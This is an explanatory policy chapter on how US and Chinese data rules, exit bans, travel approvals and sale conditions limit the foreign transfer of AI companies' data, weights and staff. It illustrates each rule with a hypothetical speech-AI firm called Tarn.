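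## Limits on sending data abroad with a company

A foreign owner can read a company's data without copying a file. If Tarn's call recordings stay on a server at home, the new owner's staff can still log in from abroad and listen to them. Export controls on technology would not stop this, because a recording of someone's call contains no information about how to build anything. The United States and China each have data rules, separate from their export controls, that cover remote access as well as file transfers.

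### Grindr and its Chinese owner

Before the United States had a general rule on data, CFIUS dealt with data transfers abroad one company at a time. The clearest case was Grindr, an American dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people. According to National Law Review's *CFIUS Filing in Mitigation* (2019), the Chinese games company Beijing Kunlun bought 61.53 per cent of Grindr for $93 million in January 2016 and the rest for $152 million in January 2018.

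Kunlun then moved Grindr's main engineering work to Beijing. Engineers there could see the photos, private messages and HIV status of millions of users, BuzzFeed News reported, though nobody had found evidence that they misused the data. CFIUS had never cleared the purchase, so it could still undo the deal, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Forces Kunlun to Unwind 2016 Acquisition of Grindr* (2019).

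CFIUS gave no public reasons. According to Malay Mail (2020), sources told Reuters that the committee feared for Americans' personal data after Kunlun gave employees in China access to the database. American officials were investigating TikTok on similar grounds at the time.

On 9 May 2019 Kunlun signed an agreement to sell all of Grindr by 30 June 2020. Until then, Kunlun's staff could not access sensitive data, and Grindr's headquarters had to stay in the United States. CFIUS also had to approve three directors, including a security director with an American security clearance. Lin reports in *Grindr's Chinese owner reaches a deal with the US government* that Kunlun could not transfer the data to China and that Grindr had to stop operating there.

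In March 2020 Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr to an investor group called San Vicente for about $608.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grindr is being sold by Chinese owner* (2020). *Deal focus* (Burroughs, 2020) gives the price as $560 million. Either price is more than twice what Kunlun had paid. The sale closed by late June.

Two of the new owners had been partners in a fund that a close associate of Kunlun's founder tried to raise to buy Grindr. Kunlun also let San Vicente delay paying more than 40 per cent of the price for up to three years. A lawyer told Reuters that such ties might raise concerns about Kunlun keeping some control, but that Kunlun could have given CFIUS assurances privately.

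### The American data security rule

The US Department of Justice's rule *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) applies even if CFIUS has not found the deal. It took effect on 8 April 2025, and duties such as audits followed that October. On its *Data Security* page, the department describes the restrictions as "effectively export controls".

The rule covers six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It restricts dealings with their governments and with "covered persons". Covered persons include companies based in those countries, foreign companies in which covered owners hold at least half the shares, and foreign individuals who live in those countries or work for such companies.

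Citizenship matters less than under the deemed-export rule. A Chinese citizen living in Boston counts as a US person, and one living in Germany is covered only if a covered company employs them or the government names them. Tarn still could not show its data to a Chinese buyer's visiting engineers, because the department treats inviting a buyer from China to collect data in the United States as evasion, which the rule forbids.

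The rule applies once the data covers enough Americans, counting everything that passes between the same two parties over 12 months.

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Certain other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, including voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
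| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

If a dataset mixes several types, the lowest of their thresholds applies. That threshold applies even if the names are removed or the files are encrypted. There is no minimum for data that a seller markets as being about government staff, or for precise locations around listed government sites.

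Suppose Tarn is American and its 200,000 hours of recordings average one hour per caller, so they cover 200,000 people. A voice print counts as biometric once someone enrols it in a recognition system. If Tarn has enrolled 1 per cent of its callers, it has 2,000 voice prints, twice the threshold. Unenrolled recordings may not count as biometric, but they could still contain regulated health or financial data.

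A covered buyer could get access to this data through three kinds of agreement that the rule restricts:

- **Vendor agreements.** Tarn hires a Chinese company to store the voice prints or maintain the software that holds them.
- **Employment agreements.** Tarn employs an engineer in China who can open the database, or appoints a director there who could demand access.
- **Investment agreements.** A Chinese company buys Tarn or a stake that could give it access, even if the contract forbids it to look.

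Tarn may sign such agreements if it follows federal security requirements meant to keep covered persons from accessing the data. It must also have a written compliance programme, commission an annual audit and keep records for ten years, according to *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore own Tarn but not be allowed to listen to its recordings. If the rule had existed in 2016, Grindr would have needed these safeguards from the day Kunlun bought its first shares.

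The weakness is that Tarn's managers would have to enforce the safeguards against their own employer. An outside auditor could help, but *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026) notes that the department also accepts internal auditors, while warning that they are often less independent.

A company may not sell or license the data itself to a covered person, whatever safeguards the parties offer. Tarn could not sell it even to its own parent company. The department gives the example of an American self-driving car company that licenses location data to its Chinese parent to develop AI. Companies in the same group may share data for routine tasks such as payroll, but not for research. The ban also covers vendor, employment and investment agreements that give access to genomic and similar molecular data.

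The rule excludes some passive investments below 10 per cent, mainly those made through stock markets and funds. Fagan, Finstuen and colleagues (2025), in *Department of Justice Issues Final Rule*, found its wording on small direct stakes in private companies confusing. Many investors back AI start-ups through such stakes. The rule does not restrict investment in a start-up that has no regulated data yet.

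An investment becomes exempt from the rule if CFIUS signs a mitigation agreement that deals with data access and expressly replaces the rule. The rule still applies if CFIUS clears the deal without conditions.

Civil fines can reach $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum fine on a $100 million sale is therefore $200 million, which few buyers could treat as a routine expense. Deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the rule, but they have cited breaches of it in wiretapping lawsuits. In June 2026, a court in Illinois let one of these cases proceed.

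A separate law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024, bars data brokers from giving Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or companies under their control. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The Act applies however few people the data covers, and it treats a company as controlled if owners from those countries hold at least 20 per cent of it.

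A broker under the Act is, broadly, a company that sells data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. If Tarn got its recordings from call centres, selling them to a Chinese company could make it a broker. The Act covers private communications, so this could apply even if Tarn had made no voice prints. MoFo (2026) reported in February that federal and state officials had recently stressed that they intended to police such transfers.

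### China's security assessment

China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both in force since 2021, restrict data exports to every foreign country. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, also counts data stored in China as exported if someone abroad can view or download it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) relaxed the requirements in March 2024. The thresholds below, which Deloitte and Hunton set out, are based on the number of people whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

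| Data sent abroad | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Any "important data" | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information on more than 1 million people | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on more than 10,000 people | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
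| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of these |

Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment to export any personal information, unless an exemption applies. Free trade zones can publish their own lists of restricted data, and companies in those zones can export unlisted data without these procedures.

Sensitive information includes biometric, medical and financial data. Important data means data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked, altered or misused it. This definition could cover a lot of data, but Pillsbury explains that companies don't need an assessment for important data unless regulators have told them, or announced publicly, that the data is important.

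Suppose Tarn is Chinese and an American buyer wants its engineers in California to examine the dataset. Tarn first counts the callers and checks whether regulators have classified any of the recordings as "important". The dataset contains voice prints of 200,000 people, far above the threshold of 10,000, so Tarn needs a security assessment.

Tarn must then assess the risks itself and agree a contract that binds the buyer to protect the data. It must also explain to the callers who will receive their information and why. If it relies on their consent, it must get separate consent for the export. Contacting 200,000 people could be harder than satisfying the regulator, and it would reveal the sale.

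Tarn applies through the provincial office of the CAC, which has five working days to check the papers. The CAC then has seven working days to accept the application and normally 45 to assess it, so the whole process takes about 12 weeks. Officials consider whether the export is necessary and how well the buyer's country protects data. The approval lasts three years and can be extended, according to Mondaq, so a buyer who plans to use the data for longer will need an extension.

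Exporting even 500 callers' voice prints from China would require a standard contract or certification, while in the United States a sample that small would fall below the threshold for biometric data. But the American rule covers fully anonymised data, which Chinese law doesn't treat as personal information. A Chinese company could therefore export its transcripts after removing everything that identifies the callers, provided that none of what remained was important data. Recordings would be much harder to anonymise, because a voice can identify the speaker.

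As with source code, the buyer might need only a report from local specialists before it signs. The report would give overall figures, such as the number of hours in each dialect.

China also has a broader power under Article 24 of the Data Security Law. Dacheng describes the article as a "catch-all" that lets officials review any data activity that may affect national security. This could include data that a company took abroad when it relocated, a possibility Dacheng raised about Manus. The thresholds would not protect Tarn from such a review.

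### Data that stays in a model

A buyer who takes only Tarn's weights may still get some of its data, because models can memorise parts of what they were trained on. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Some contained people's names and telephone numbers.

Tarn's recordings take up 600 times as much space as its weights, so the weights cannot contain most of the sound. But at 150 words a minute, a transcript of all 200,000 hours would fill about 11 gigabytes, roughly half the size of the weights file, so file size alone doesn't show whether the model has memorised what was said. If Tarn stores the voice prints in a separate database, it can send the weights without them.

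The American rule addresses this problem directly. In the department's example, a company has made a chatbot that can reveal the health data it learned from. The company may not license the chatbot to its Chinese parent if the company knows or should know that users could extract regulated amounts of that data. Selling the weights would raise the same problem, and the buyer could test them for as long as it liked without the seller noticing.

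The thresholds still apply, so a model that revealed the illnesses of 50 people would normally fall outside the rule. It is difficult to prove that a model will not reveal more, since a failed attempt to extract data may only mean that the tester used the wrong method. A careful seller would test the model anyway, because a seller who did not know what the model could reveal may still be liable if it should have known.

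China's position is less clear. Dacheng lists model weights among the items that could raise questions under the data rules if sent abroad. If nobody could identify a person from Tarn's weights, Tarn could argue that they contain no personal information. It would still have to check the export catalogue, which could restrict the weights as technology.

### Which sales the rules would stop

The table applies both countries' data rules to Tarn, assuming that it has voice prints of 200,000 people and no important data.

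| Deal | American Tarn, Chinese buyer | Chinese Tarn, American buyer |
|---|---|---|
| All the shares | Allowed if Tarn keeps the buyer away from the data | Allowed, but foreign staff need an approved export to see the data |
| The dataset alone | Prohibited | Needs a security assessment |
| The weights alone | Prohibited if Tarn should know that they reveal regulated amounts of data | Probably allowed if they identify nobody |
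| Key staff, without files | Not covered | Not covered |

The American rule is stricter towards a few countries and much looser towards the rest. It would not restrict a Japanese company's purchase of Tarn. Tarn could license the voice prints to its new parent if the contract barred the parent from reselling them to a covered person. The parent could then hire database managers living in China, as long as Tarn had not arranged this to evade the rule. China's rules would apply equally to a Japanese or an American buyer.

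Neither country's personal data rules protect a valuable dataset that has nothing to do with real people. The data security rule excludes information that does not relate to an individual, even when it is a trade secret. If Tarn had paid actors to record invented calls and then deleted everything linking the recordings to the actors, it might still have trouble selling their voices to a Chinese company, but it could sell the scripts. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms are selling specialised AI training data to Chinese laboratories, and argues that officials could stop them under existing law.

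## Limits on the movement of AI staff

If Tarn's chief scientist resigns and moves to a job abroad without taking any files, the data rules do not apply, and most ownership and export rules do not prevent the move. Officials can order Tarn to delete a file or keep its weights in the country, but they have much less power over the scientist, who can resign or challenge an order in court and has a right under international law to leave the country.

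A government can try to limit what staff teach, what work they do or where they travel. Export rules already restrict some teaching, including sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the country (a "deemed export"), but these rules are hard to enforce because officials seldom hear what engineers tell each other. Travel is easier to police because most people who leave a country pass a border officer. In 2026 China linked its border checks to its technology export rules.

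### China's exit bans

State Council Decree No. 841 sets out when the Chinese authorities may stop citizens from leaving the country. The State Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the order in 中国军网's *中华人民共和国国务院令 第841号* (2026). Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July, which CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* gives as the publication date. The government released it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September.

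Article 4 of the decree, which Xinhua's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026) prints in full, gives three grounds for a ban.

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the detention |
| Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after the person returns |
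| A breach of export control or technology trade rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central government department | None stated |

*China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) also notes that bans on the technology ground have no fixed time limit. A ban for teaching foreigners a restricted technique could therefore last longer than one for a crime committed abroad.

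Suppose Tarn is Chinese and its speaker recognition is on the restricted list. The chief scientist spends a week in California teaching a buyer's engineers how it works, without an export licence, then flies home. The commerce ministry could ban the scientist from leaving again if it found that the lessons broke the export rules and might endanger industrial or technological security, whether or not they had done any harm.

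The ministry would then tell the immigration authorities, who enforce the ban at the border. The ministry must also give the scientist written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how to challenge the decision. It may withhold this if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, notes that a person might then learn of the ban only at the airport.

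The decree creates no appeal procedure of its own. Chinese administrative law generally lets people ask an authority to reconsider its decision, and then sue, but both are difficult for someone who has not received the reasons for the decision. Officials could most easily cite national security and withhold the notice when a ban concerns sensitive technology.

Song and Guan, writing for the law firm Han Kun, stress that the authorities may not bar people from leaving China solely because of their job or employer. They trace the new ground for exit bans to Article 12(5) of China's exit and entry law, which since 2013 has let central government departments stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security and interests. Officials could still try to use that vaguer power against an engineer who had broken no export rule.

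The decree also lets immigration officers check why someone is travelling. They can ask for documents and electronic data, and can refuse exit to anyone who lies, such as an engineer who claims to be going on holiday but has a job interview at a foreign laboratory. An organisation that issues a false invitation letter can be fined up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000).

Han Kun advises companies to check, before a technical employee travels, whether the trip involves controlled technology or sensitive data. One reason is that China's new rules on outbound investment also restrict sending staff abroad to transfer prohibited technology. Song and Guan recommend particular care when a core team relocates, when staff join a foreign competitor, or when a change of control will take technology abroad. CMS expects technology deals with Chinese companies to take longer as a result.

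Hamamoto found no detailed implementing rules by 6 November 2026, and no reported case of a ban imposed on the technology ground. He cites a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo that the decree appears to cover Chinese engineers who work for foreign companies. Engineers at a foreign buyer's new Chinese subsidiary could therefore be unable to visit head office.

Explaining the decree to Xinhua on the day of its release, officials from the justice, public security and immigration departments said that some people had left China in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology abroad. In September the Justice Ministry denied that the decree would make travel harder for ordinary people, and said that citizens could still go abroad for tourism, family visits, business or study.

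The Chinese government has a reasonable argument for acting at the border, because once the chief scientist has settled in California, a fine or prison sentence from China has little effect and no court can recover the know-how. But a scientist who has to stay in China can still teach foreign engineers by video call. The export rules cover those calls, although officials would find them about as hard to detect as conversations abroad. An exit ban is more useful for keeping the scientist from working at a foreign laboratory for years.

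### Travel approvals at private AI companies

Separately from the decree, some Chinese AI specialists reportedly need permission before every trip abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (26 May 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that government agencies had begun requiring this at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026).

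The restrictions reportedly cover start-up founders and senior researchers as well as executives. According to Business Today (2026), Bloomberg found that officials choose people by their relevance to national technology priorities, not by job title alone. China had previously restricted travel mainly for university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies, according to the South Korean news site inews24's account of Bloomberg's reporting.

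On 28 September Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Two of the sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the change, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported that this was not a blanket travel ban and that Bloomberg could not establish whether the rule applied to the families of all restricted staff.

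An executive at a Chinese AI chip company told the newspaper Sing Tao that the company had for years restricted the movement of staff with access to secrets, who needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. The executive said that their families could still travel and their children could apply to study abroad. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report, which described restrictions on only some families, but it suggests that practice varies between companies.

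Bloomberg reported these approvals almost four months before Decree No. 841 took effect, so they must have started on some other basis. They also apply to people who have broken no rule, whereas the decree requires a breach for a ban on technology grounds.

Song and Guan draw a similar distinction for public officials. An official who travels without an employer's permission has broken an internal rule, but border officers can enforce a ban only if a competent authority has formally imposed one. It is unclear how far this distinction would help a DeepSeek engineer, because Bloomberg's sources said the approvals came from government authorities, not only the employer.

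A specialist's spouse or child usually has no know-how to take abroad. One plausible reason for restricting their travel is that a specialist whose family is still in China is more likely to return from a business trip. The restriction would also make it harder for a whole family to emigrate without attracting attention.

Travel approvals could matter as much to a foreign buyer as an export licence. If Tarn were Chinese and its founders were on the list, they might need permission to attend negotiations in California, and the buyer could not count on moving the team there afterwards. The buyer might have to keep Tarn's laboratory in China, where the team would remain under the same controls. China also barred the founders of Manus from leaving the country because of the sale of their company to Meta.

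### Limits on work and destinations elsewhere

Hamamoto compared the decree with American and Japanese export rules and found that the United States and Japan control the transfer of technology but not the departure of people who know it. If Tarn were American, its chief scientist could fly to Shanghai without an export licence but might need one to explain controlled technology there.

Other American rules limit some of the work that Americans may do for foreign firms. These rules apply to people rather than goods, so they can bind an engineer who leaves the country without files or equipment. The engineer may still travel and take a different job. The rules are harder to enforce than a border check, but an engineer who hopes to return to the United States has a strong reason to obey them.

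Publicly funded researchers in Taiwan may need permission to visit mainland China, but this requirement is much narrower than the approvals Bloomberg described. It covers only one destination, so it would not prevent a researcher from meeting a Chinese company's engineers in Singapore. Researchers can also find out about it in advance.

### Hiring deals

Travel restrictions do not address deals in which a buyer openly recruits a team and pays its company, as Microsoft did with Inflection and Google did with Windsurf. Two other deals were larger. In August 2024 Google hired the two founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and part of its research team, and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the company's language models. In December 2025, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from Groq, which designs chips for running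 AI models, and hired its founder and other senior staff.

In both cases, the company kept operating with new leadership. The licence fee helps explain why owners agree to such deals. If key staff resigned without one, the investors would own a much less valuable company. A large fee lets the company pay its investors, and the licence reduces the risk that the company will sue the buyer for using its technology. Much of the price may therefore be for the team, even though the contract describes it as a payment for technology.

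Suppose an American company offers jobs to the 12 engineers who built Tarn's speaker recognition and pays Tarn for a licence, but buys no shares. Investment review and export controls may cover the licence, but they do not stop the engineers from accepting the jobs.

The American company could also do without the licence. That would raise its risk of a trade secrets lawsuit, but officials would have even less to review. If the engineers rebuilt the system from general experience, it might be hard to prove that any controlled technology had left the country.

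China's merger rules could cover more of the deal. Dacheng explains that under these rules, a merger includes gaining control of another company, or decisive influence over it, through contracts or "other means". A hiring deal might qualify if it gave the buyer real control over a company's staff, technology or data. This would be easier to argue if the buyer hired almost the whole team than if it hired 12 of Tarn's 40 employees and left the managers in charge.

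The parties have to file only if at least two of the companies involved each had more than 800 million yuan (about $110 million) of turnover in mainland China in the previous year. Together, the companies must also have had more than 12 billion yuan worldwide or 4 billion yuan in mainland China. The American buyer might be large enough, but a start-up like Tarn would almost certainly fall short.

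China's market regulator can still require a filing below the thresholds if it has evidence that a deal restricts or may restrict competition. This test is poorly suited to security concerns. If ten other companies sold good speech models, the regulator would struggle to show that the loss of Tarn's team harmed competition, even if the team knew something of great military value. If the regulator did find harm, it could stop the licence and the payment, but merger law gives it no power to make the engineers keep working for Tarn.

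### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty adopted in 1966, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A government may restrict this right only by law, and only when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. The restriction must also be consistent with the other rights in the treaty.

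In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said that a restriction must be suitable for its purpose, be the least intrusive measure that would work, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The committee also expects governments to give reasons and handle cases quickly. It said that a government may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets.

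China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it, so its detailed obligations do not bind China as they bind the United States, which has ratified it. The treaty is still a useful standard for comparing the controls.

The decree's technology ground meets some of the treaty's requirements. It is in a published law, it requires a breach, and officials normally have to give reasons. A ban on someone who had illegally taught a foreign army how to use an AI system would be relatively easy to defend. But the decree also protects "industrial security". A ban imposed only to keep Tarn ahead of its competitors would be much harder to defend, because the treaty does not list a country's commercial lead among the reasons for restricting travel.

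Another weakness is that the ban has no time limit. The UK's competition authority reasoned in the Inflection case that AI technology ages quickly. If so, much of what the chief scientist knows about Tarn's current model will be of little use to a competitor in three years. A longer ban would then restrict the scientist just as severely while protecting much less. The government could impose a fixed term and review it each year.

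Officials might reply that milder measures do not work. They could let the scientist travel on condition of not discussing controlled technology, but they could not monitor conversations in California. This is a serious argument when someone has already broken the rules. It is weaker for a researcher restricted only for working at an important company, a case close to the committee's example of state secrets, and weaker still for that researcher's children.

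The employer's interests also differ from the employee's. If a government blocks its sale, Tarn can negotiate compensation or at least find another buyer. An engineer who cannot leave may lose a career abroad despite having no say in the deal that worried officials. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that Australia and its partners should keep researchers through better funding, a sense of civic purpose and carefully designed security safeguards, rather than copy China's coercive controls.

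### Where AI researchers work

Chinese officials have some reason to worry about losing researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person in China had "made the opposite journey". The comparison appears to be between people already working in each country in 2025, including those who moved years earlier, so it does not show that 30 researchers left China that year for each one who arrived. It also does not measure how many Chinese researchers stayed at home.

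China was keeping or attracting a growing share of top AI researchers before the travel approvals that Bloomberg reported in 2026. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Between 2019 and 2022, the share who had taken their first degree in China rose from 29 to 47 per cent, and the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent. The figures cover only people who publish at one conference, so they may leave out engineers whose employers keep their work secret.

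Private companies employ many of the people China now wants to keep. InternetUA, citing Bloomberg, reports that much of China's elite AI workforce emerged after ChatGPT's release, mostly at large technology companies and start-ups. This helps explain why the government would extend to these workers controls it once used mainly for state employees.

The controls could also discourage people from returning to China. A Chinese researcher in California who is considering a job at DeepSeek now has to ask whether they could leave again and whether their family could travel. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. If so, some will leave before they are important enough for officials to notice.

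The restrictions may affect staff differently depending on how prominent they are. Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects elite researchers and founders to still have the networks and resources to move between countries, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. Li says in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning unwritten know-how. The travel approvals that Bloomberg describes would have a different effect within China, because they restrict the most prominent people first.

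## How sale conditions are written, monitored and enforced

Even if a government cannot stop engineers from resigning, it can bind the company that employs them. When it approves a foreign sale with conditions, the buyer accepts duties concerning the company's code, data, staff and management. American officials usually put these duties in a mitigation agreement, while a British minister imposes them in a final order. Most of the details stay secret, but the US Treasury publishes short accounts of the breaches it has punished, and these are the best public evidence of how conditions fail.

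### Conditions on code and data

Domestic custody is the simplest condition on code. The buyer may own Tarn, but the source code and weights must stay on servers in Tarn's country, on a network that the buyer's staff cannot access. In 2025 CFIUS required some companies to separate their computer networks and restricted communications between some American businesses and their foreign investors.

Sensitive assets can be exposed on the day a sale closes. U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement* describes a sale in which the parties had promised to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary but did not make sure that this happened when the deal closed, so the foreign buyer could have gained access. In 2024 the parties agreed to an $18 million penalty, and the buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary. An AI company could make the same mistake just by leaving an old backup on a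 server that the new parent manages.

Officials can also limit who may read the repository where programmers keep their source code. The company names the permitted engineers and logs each time one of them opens a file. Treasury mentions a company that received a warning letter instead of a fine after it failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. Even a perfect log would not show whether an authorised engineer had photographed the screen or described the code to a colleague.

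A government can also require the buyer to license the technology instead of taking ownership of it. Israel's lower charge for licensing within a multinational encourages this. The licensor can cancel the licence if the buyer breaks its terms, but the buyer would still have its copy of the technology. If the buyer also owns the licensor, nobody in the group has much reason to cancel, so the government would need the power to order cancellation.

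Escrow is meant to protect a country if a new owner stops supporting a product it depends on. The company deposits its code, weights and build instructions with a neutral agent, who releases them if the company stops supplying the product. CFIUS seeks the same protection in its published conditions through promises of continued supply and rights the government can use if the company leaves a line of business. An incomplete or outdated escrow deposit is of little use, so somebody has to rebuild the product from it regularly to check it. Escrow also does not stop the buyer from copying the deposited material.

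Conditions on data usually require the company to store it locally and record who opens it. T-Mobile US signed a national security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint, another telephone company, because the combined business would have a foreign owner. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and reported some incidents late. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), the company said technical problems had affected a few law enforcement requests for information. Neither CFIUS nor T-Mobile said the foreign parent had obtained any of the data. Storing data locally therefore does little to protect it if the company holding it has weak security.

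### Conditions on staff and management

Governments try to keep a working team in the country by requiring the buyer to keep a minimum number of research jobs, spend a minimum amount on research or leave the work where it is for a set period. Israel, for example, lowers its charge for buyers who keep research jobs for three years. Officials can easily count jobs, but the count does not measure skill. A buyer could replace the 12 engineers who built Tarn's speaker recognition with 12 recent graduates and still meet the quota. Bonuses paid to the engineers only after three years would do more to keep them, although a rival could offer to match the bonuses.

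CFIUS sometimes bars certain categories of people from specific positions, and may require approval before foreign nationals visit. Nationality limits are awkward for AI companies because they recruit internationally. A citizen can also pass on a method as easily as a foreigner can.

The government can limit the buyer's influence over management by requiring a security director, a government-approved board member who oversees compliance. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, approved outsiders vote the buyer's shares. British ministers have used similar terms. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes a case involving the companies Ligeance and Sichuan, in which ministers had representatives of the buyer and the target removed from a sensitive subsidiary's board and a government observer added.

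Requiring a company to have a security director doesn't help if the director is removed and not replaced. In one American case, the majority shareholders had all the company's independent directors removed, which left the security post vacant and the board's security committee defunct. The company paid $8.5 million in 2024 in a settlement that also closed an investigation into possible transfers of intellectual property to third parties. A better agreement would keep the security director in office until the government had approved a successor.

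The American government went further in 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for $14.1 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase that January, and PublicSource reports that the prospect of a permanent ban forced Nippon to improve its offer. The new offer included a "golden share", a single share that lets the President appoint a director and veto specific decisions, such as moving production or jobs abroad, changing U.S. Steel's name or headquarters, or cutting promised investment.

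Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) describes some of the conditions of the sale. Nippon may not close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other American production site before 18 June 2035, except for temporary idling or events beyond its control. It must also invest $10.8 billion by 2028.

The government used its new leverage within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, then reversed the decision. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) describes this as a use of the President's power, while the White House statement quoted in Transport Topics (2025) refers to a "threat" to invoke it. In a letter that November, Trump (2025) confirmed that he held the share. He also chose a Commerce Department official to exercise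 some of its powers and appointed another to the board.

David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that the government does not normally receive shares in companies it reviews. A veto is flexible because officials do not have to predict every future decision when they write the agreement, but this also means the buyer cannot know how a later president will use it. A veto also suits a steelworks better than an AI company, because everyone in Granite City would notice if the plant closed, while an engineer could copy Tarn's weights without a board vote.

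A right to buy the company back would let a government act after a veto had failed. The government could use it if the owner closed the laboratory or seriously breached its promises. The sale conditions would need to include a method for setting the price, such as an independent valuation, because the owner could otherwise demand any price. The government would also risk paying for a company whose engineers had left and whose model was out of date.

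### The Oxford Ionics order clause by clause

The UK government's conditions on IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics consist of two short clauses. They bind only the two companies, so an Oxford Ionics engineer who resigns and joins a laboratory in the United States does not breach the order.

One clause requires the companies to host "current and future generations" of Oxford Ionics' quantum hardware in Britain. Without the word "future", IonQ could have left an old machine in Oxford and moved its successors abroad. But IonQ planned to build Oxford Ionics' technology into its own systems, according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Completes Acquisition of Oxford Ionics, Rapidly Accelerating Its Quantum Computing Roadmap* (2025), so the companies and officials could disagree about whether a combined machine counts as Oxford Ionics' hardware.

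The other clause requires them to maintain Oxford Ionics' science, engineering and infrastructure functions in Britain with "suitably qualified and experienced personnel". This is a better test than a headcount because it would rule out replacing the experts with beginners, but it is harder to enforce. The published notice gives no minimum number of staff, no budget and no end date, so officials would have to argue about when a shrinking team had stopped maintaining those functions.

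Before the decision, Leonidas Theodosiou, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *UK Set to Review Acquisition of Quantum Startup on National Security Grounds* (2025), expected officials to ask whether the intellectual property could move to the United States and become subject to American export controls. The published conditions do not cover this. If IonQ improves the technology in the United States, a British customer might need an American licence to receive the improved version.

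The government publishes a notice and not the full order, so the companies may have stricter duties that outsiders cannot see.

### Draft terms for Tarn

An American company has agreed to pay $100 million for all of Tarn's shares. Tarn's government is content for the transcription technology to leave, but wants to keep the speaker recognition and the callers' recordings at home. It could propose these terms:

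| Term | What the buyer still gets | What the state still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-recognition code and weights stay on a separate network at home, and only 15 named engineers may open them | Results from the model, through an online service | An authorised engineer copies or explains the code |
| The parent may send the model at most 5,000 hours of audio a month | Enough use for many products | The parent trains its own model on the results |
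| Recordings stay at home, with no access from abroad | Overall statistics, and better models trained on the data | A break-in, or a model that reveals what callers said |
| Tarn keeps at least 25 technical staff at home for three years, and the 12 key engineers receive bonuses at the end | A working team | The engineers leave anyway, or teach the parent's staff |
| A security director controls access and stays until the government approves a successor | All other management decisions | The director misses something, or defers to the owner |
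| Tarn deposits its code and weights in escrow every three months | Full use of the product | The deposit does not work when needed |
| The government may buy the speaker-recognition business at an independent valuation if Tarn closes it | The sale price | Little of value remains |

The buyer could still copy the transcription system, collect Tarn's profits and decide what the company works on next. It might offer less than $100 million, though, because it could not merge the two engineering teams or move the speaker recognition into its own products.

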